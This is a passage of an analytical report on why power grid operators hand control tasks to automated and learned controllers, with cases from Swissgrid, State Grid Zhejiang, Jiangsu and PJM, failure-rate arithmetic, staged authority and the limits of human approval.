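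Swissgrid wanted to reduce manual work and capture savings that its operators were missing, according to its *Optimizer Autopilot*. Its procurement costs fell from 684.5 million francs in 2024 to 462.6 million in 2025, which Swissgrid (2026) attributes mainly to better procurement and the Autopilot. Swissgrid puts the Autopilot's own savings at only tens of millions. Activations of one type of control energy also fell by 22% in the first ten months of 2025, which Swissgrid (2026) attributes partly to the Autopilot. But solar forecasts improved over the same period, and the Autopilot was fully live for only about six of those months.

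Steiner is a communication manager at Swissgrid, and the article gives no error rate, limit on activations or fallback procedure. The article is therefore good evidence that Swissgrid trusts the Autopilot, but not that this trust is justified.

### Six explanations and the cases they miss

| Possible reason for automating a task | Cases that fit | Cases it fails to explain |
|---|---|---|
| People have too little time to act | Relays, under-frequency load shedding, remedial action schemes | Automatic generation control, the Autopilot and Xinchang, where people had time; Spain's reactors, which people switched by hand although they had too little |
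| Engineers can verify the behaviour in advance | Relays, remedial action schemes, automatic generation control | Xinchang and the Autopilot, which have no published verification; Spain's reactors, which a simple rule could have switched |
| The worst action is small or easy to reverse | Transformer steps, automatic generation control, Xinchang | Load shedding and remedial action schemes, which are drastic; Spain's reactors |
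| It is clear who answers for a failure | Chinese dispatch tools that only advise because the law is unclear | The Autopilot and Xinchang, where nobody has explained who would answer for an error |
| The gain over existing tools is large | The Autopilot; PJM's abandoned projects, which offered too little | Topology actions in Germany, which could save a lot but still need a person |
| Habit and caution have not stood in the way | Spain's reactors, and the Autopilot's slow start | The Nordic countries' automated balancing and the Autopilot's quick finish, which both overturned long habits |

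The tasks in the table differ in many ways at once, so comparing pairs of similar cases is more informative. Spain switched its shunt reactors by hand, while France switched about half of its comparable equipment automatically. The physics, the size of the action and the time available are much the same in both countries, so the remaining explanations for the difference are habit or a different view of the benefits of automation.

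State Grid Zhejiang's Guangqing tool only advises dispatchers on 220-kilovolt substations in Hangzhou, while the company's program in Xinchang apparently acts by itself on lines of 35 kilovolts and below. The company and the law are the same in both places, so the most likely reason for the difference is that a mistake in Xinchang would affect fewer people. The two tools also differ in design, which weakens the comparison.

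In Switzerland, the authority to activate control energy changed between December 2024 and June 2025, although the task and the time people had for it stayed the same. The change came from a better tool, the prospect of savings and support from managers.

Accountability only partly explains why grid operators trust relays more than learned controllers. Under NERC's standards, an operator would answer for a learned controller just as it does for its relays. Unlike a relay, though, a trained policy has no written rule to compare its actions with after an accident, so some of what operators call accountability is a problem of verification.

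Two explanations together fit most cases. Grid operators accept drastic automatic actions if the rule is simple, as with load shedding. They sometimes accept complicated automatic decisions if a mistake is small or quick to correct. The Autopilot seems to be an example, because although Swissgrid occasionally has to activate more than 800 megawatts, an error shows up in the grid's balance within minutes and operators can reverse it. People make the decisions that are both complicated and potentially drastic, such as PJM's load-shedding plans and topology actions on a transmission network. Cassiadoro and colleagues describe how the opening of a single busbar coupler in Europe overloaded several lines and split the grid in two within 20 seconds.

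Spain's reactors are still an exception, because switching them is simple and reversible. Habit is the best remaining explanation, but it is also the hardest to test, because people who wanted the change can blame almost any delay on habit.

### What 1.7 failures a day would mean

The developers of the Jiangsu voltage controller reported valid controls in 99.41% of cases. A controller that acts every five minutes makes 288 decisions a day. At that rate it would fail in

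0.0059 × 288 = 1.7 intervals a day, or about 620 a year.

Whether a grid operator could accept this depends on what a failure does.

Suppose first that each failure produces a harmless set point, which keeps every voltage within limits but doesn't reduce the power lost in the lines. If losses are normally 10 megawatts and a good set point cuts them by 3.64%, each failure wastes 0.03 megawatt-hours. At €60 per megawatt-hour, that costs less than €2 per failure, or about €1,100 a year in total. The successful intervals would save about €190,000 a year, so nobody would keep a person on shift to prevent the failures.

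If a runtime safety check instead blocks each failed action, a failure matters only when the grid already had a problem that needed correcting. Judging by the voltage problems that the Jiangsu controller couldn't fully fix, a person would have to step in about once every five days.

Operators could not tolerate the controller if every failure disconnected a line. If each line took four hours to restore, there would be a 25% chance that another line was still out when one tripped. The grid would then be missing two lines at once about every two and a half days, and N-1 security covers the loss of only one.

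The real mix of failures would probably be far milder. If one failure in 100 tripped a line, there would be 6.2 trips a year. A safety check that caught 95% of them would leave 0.31 a year, or about one every three years. A person who then reviewed every remaining action and caught 60% of the bad ones would reduce that to about one every eight years.

That last improvement is doubtful. The reviewer would have to check 288 proposals a day, which would take nearly five hours at one minute each. Only about one in 340,000 would be dangerous, and hardly anyone could stay alert for an error that rare. An error in the network model would also distort both the safety check and the reviewer's simulation.

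Showing a person only the blocked actions would make more sense. Even if the check wrongly blocked 2% of good actions, the person would have about seven cases a day to review, leaving enough time to study each properly.

### How a system gains authority

In principle, a grid operator can widen a controller's authority in stages, each of which tests something different.

| Stage | What the company can learn | Documented case |
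|---|---|---|
| Offline tests | Whether the controller works on past or simulated data | PJM's exchange forecast, which did well but stalled for lack of staff |
| Shadow mode | Whether it copes with live data | Probably the main Jiangsu controller |
| Advice | Whether people understand it and use it | GridOptions, still at this stage; Swissgrid's first prototype, which operators hardly used |
| Approval | Whether its commands are good enough to carry out | PJM's dispatch software, which isn't a learned controller |
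| Closed loop within limits | Whether it works without a person | The Autopilot, although Swissgrid hasn't published its limits; apparently Xinchang |

No published case shows a learned system going through all five. Swissgrid's tool began as several master's theses and entered the control room as an advisory tool. According to Steiner, operators asked why a machine should suddenly do better than people who had been activating control energy for decades, and they found the tool time-consuming. Swissgrid brought in interns to help the control room use it more, and the teams involved eventually agreed to try full automation, which they introduced between January and May 2025.

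The advice stage can therefore hold back a good tool. Reading a recommendation and carrying it out by hand adds to a control room operator's work, while most of the benefit comes only with automation. Low use then looks like low trust, and the company collects little evidence about how good the advice is. This is less of a problem for GridOptions, because operators planning the next day's layout have time to read the proposals.

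Shadow mode has a different weakness, which is that rare errors take a long time to find. If a controller runs for *n* intervals without a serious error, the true error rate could still be as high as about 3/*n*, at the usual 95% confidence. To show that serious errors happen less than once a year, a controller that acts every five minutes would need

3 × 105,120 = 315,360 intervals, or three years without an error.

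Each retraining would at least partly restart the count, and the Jiangsu controller had a new version twice a week. Shadow mode also cannot show how the grid would have responded to the commands.

Grid operators can't realistically wait for this kind of proof, so they limit the damage a controller could do. For example, the Jiangsu developers planned their closed-loop pilot for one small zone.

### Does caution waste network capacity?

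Critics of this caution can cite the high cost of grid congestion. Managing it in Germany cost about €2.3 billion in 2021 and €4.2 billion in 2022, according to Merz's slides. Topology actions could avoid some of that cost, but Barbieri said TenneT wasn't using them fully, and Cassiadoro and colleagues say they are underused in North America too.

Gardner and colleagues tested topology actions on a simulated grid based on the German network expected in 2037. Over 12 hours, these lowered their measure of costs by 47.3% but required 76 switching actions, which they doubted operators would accept. When they kept one layout for the last seven hours, costs rose by no more than 0.5%.

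This caution costs money, but operators may be able to get most of the savings without a closed loop, by having a person approve a few well-chosen changes a day ahead. The German researchers' main obstacle was that their software couldn't check everything that matters, and giving it more authority wouldn't solve that.

#### A test from data centres

The argument about speed is stronger. Data centres can disconnect from the grid within seconds and switch to their own generators when their protection equipment detects an unusual voltage. NERC's *Agenda Board of Trustees Meeting* (2026) reports that NERC has studied many such events since 2022 and that planning studies had not predicted them. On 4 May 2026, NERC issued a Level 3 alert, the third it has ever sent. Its *Large Loads Action Plan Q2 2026 Update* (2026) explains that these changes in demand leave "little or no room for real-time responses".

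If slow people were the main problem and learned controllers the answer, this alert would have been a natural place to recommend them. NERC's *Essential Action to Industry* (2026) lists seven actions, none of which mentions machine learning or gives control room software more authority. NERC wants companies to:

1. collect better data about data centres and model them properly
2. study how much of this demand the grid could lose, and set limits
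3. review a site again when it grows or changes its use
4. test new sites before they start operating
5. correct weaknesses in the grid and help data centres stay connected through brief faults
6. install fault recorders
7. set up communication between control rooms and data centres

The actions are not mandatory, although companies had to report on their progress by 3 August.

Before that deadline, at 7:56 on 22 July, a 230-kilovolt line failed in northern Virginia and protection equipment correctly disconnected it. Data centres using 2,970 megawatts disconnected from the grid, which raised the voltage, and a second wave of 1,099 megawatts followed. PJM puts the total at about 3,800 megawatts, less than the sum of the two waves, and calls it the largest such event in its history. Two earlier events in the same area had each involved about 1,500 megawatts.

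PJM (2026) reports that the area control error reached +3,928 megawatts and frequency rose to 60.092 hertz. PJM's control room reduced generation and used reactive power equipment to lower the voltage. It brought the control error back within its limit in nine minutes, and NERC's standard allows 30.

People were fast enough to restore the balance, but they could hardly have prevented the second wave. A quick automatic response to the rising voltage might have prevented it, and a conventional device could provide that response, much like the automatic reactors that experts recommended after the Spanish blackout. A learned controller would have had a particular disadvantage, because a simulator based on the planning models of the time would not have shown so many data centres disconnecting. PJM's staff had warned about this kind of unforeseen situation two years earlier.

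PJM wants data centres to stay connected through ordinary faults, which would remove the need for a fast response. Savalia (2026), in *3 GW Off PJM, Again*, also expects this to become mandatory soon. FERC had already ordered NERC on 16 July to submit a first set of standards for these customers by the end of the year, but PJM does not expect the requirements for staying connected until 2027. Patel (2026), in *NERC, PJM Advance Computational Load Reliability Requirements*, reports that NERC and PJM sent FERC separate proposals in November.

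### Does approval amount to control?

Other critics worry that human approval is already a weaker check than it appears. An operator reviewing PJM's load-shedding plan, for example, could simulate it and confirm that it prevents overloads after each of the ten possible failures. With PJM's existing tools, it would be much harder to tell whether the plan cuts off more customers than necessary, so the operator would have authority to reject the plan but little basis for preferring another.

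Time pressure makes this worse. In their design for real-time emergencies, Koster and colleagues expect the operator to act largely on intuition and spend as little time as possible deciding. The operator's main influence would come earlier, from restricting the software's search.

Swissgrid's operators don't approve each balancing activation, so there is no approval step that could be mistaken for a safeguard. They check the results afterwards, which suits balancing better than topology actions because balancing mistakes show up sooner.

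Human approval is most useful when the operator checks something the software leaves out. For example, German operators may check short-circuit currents or crew availability, which the optimiser can't yet assess.
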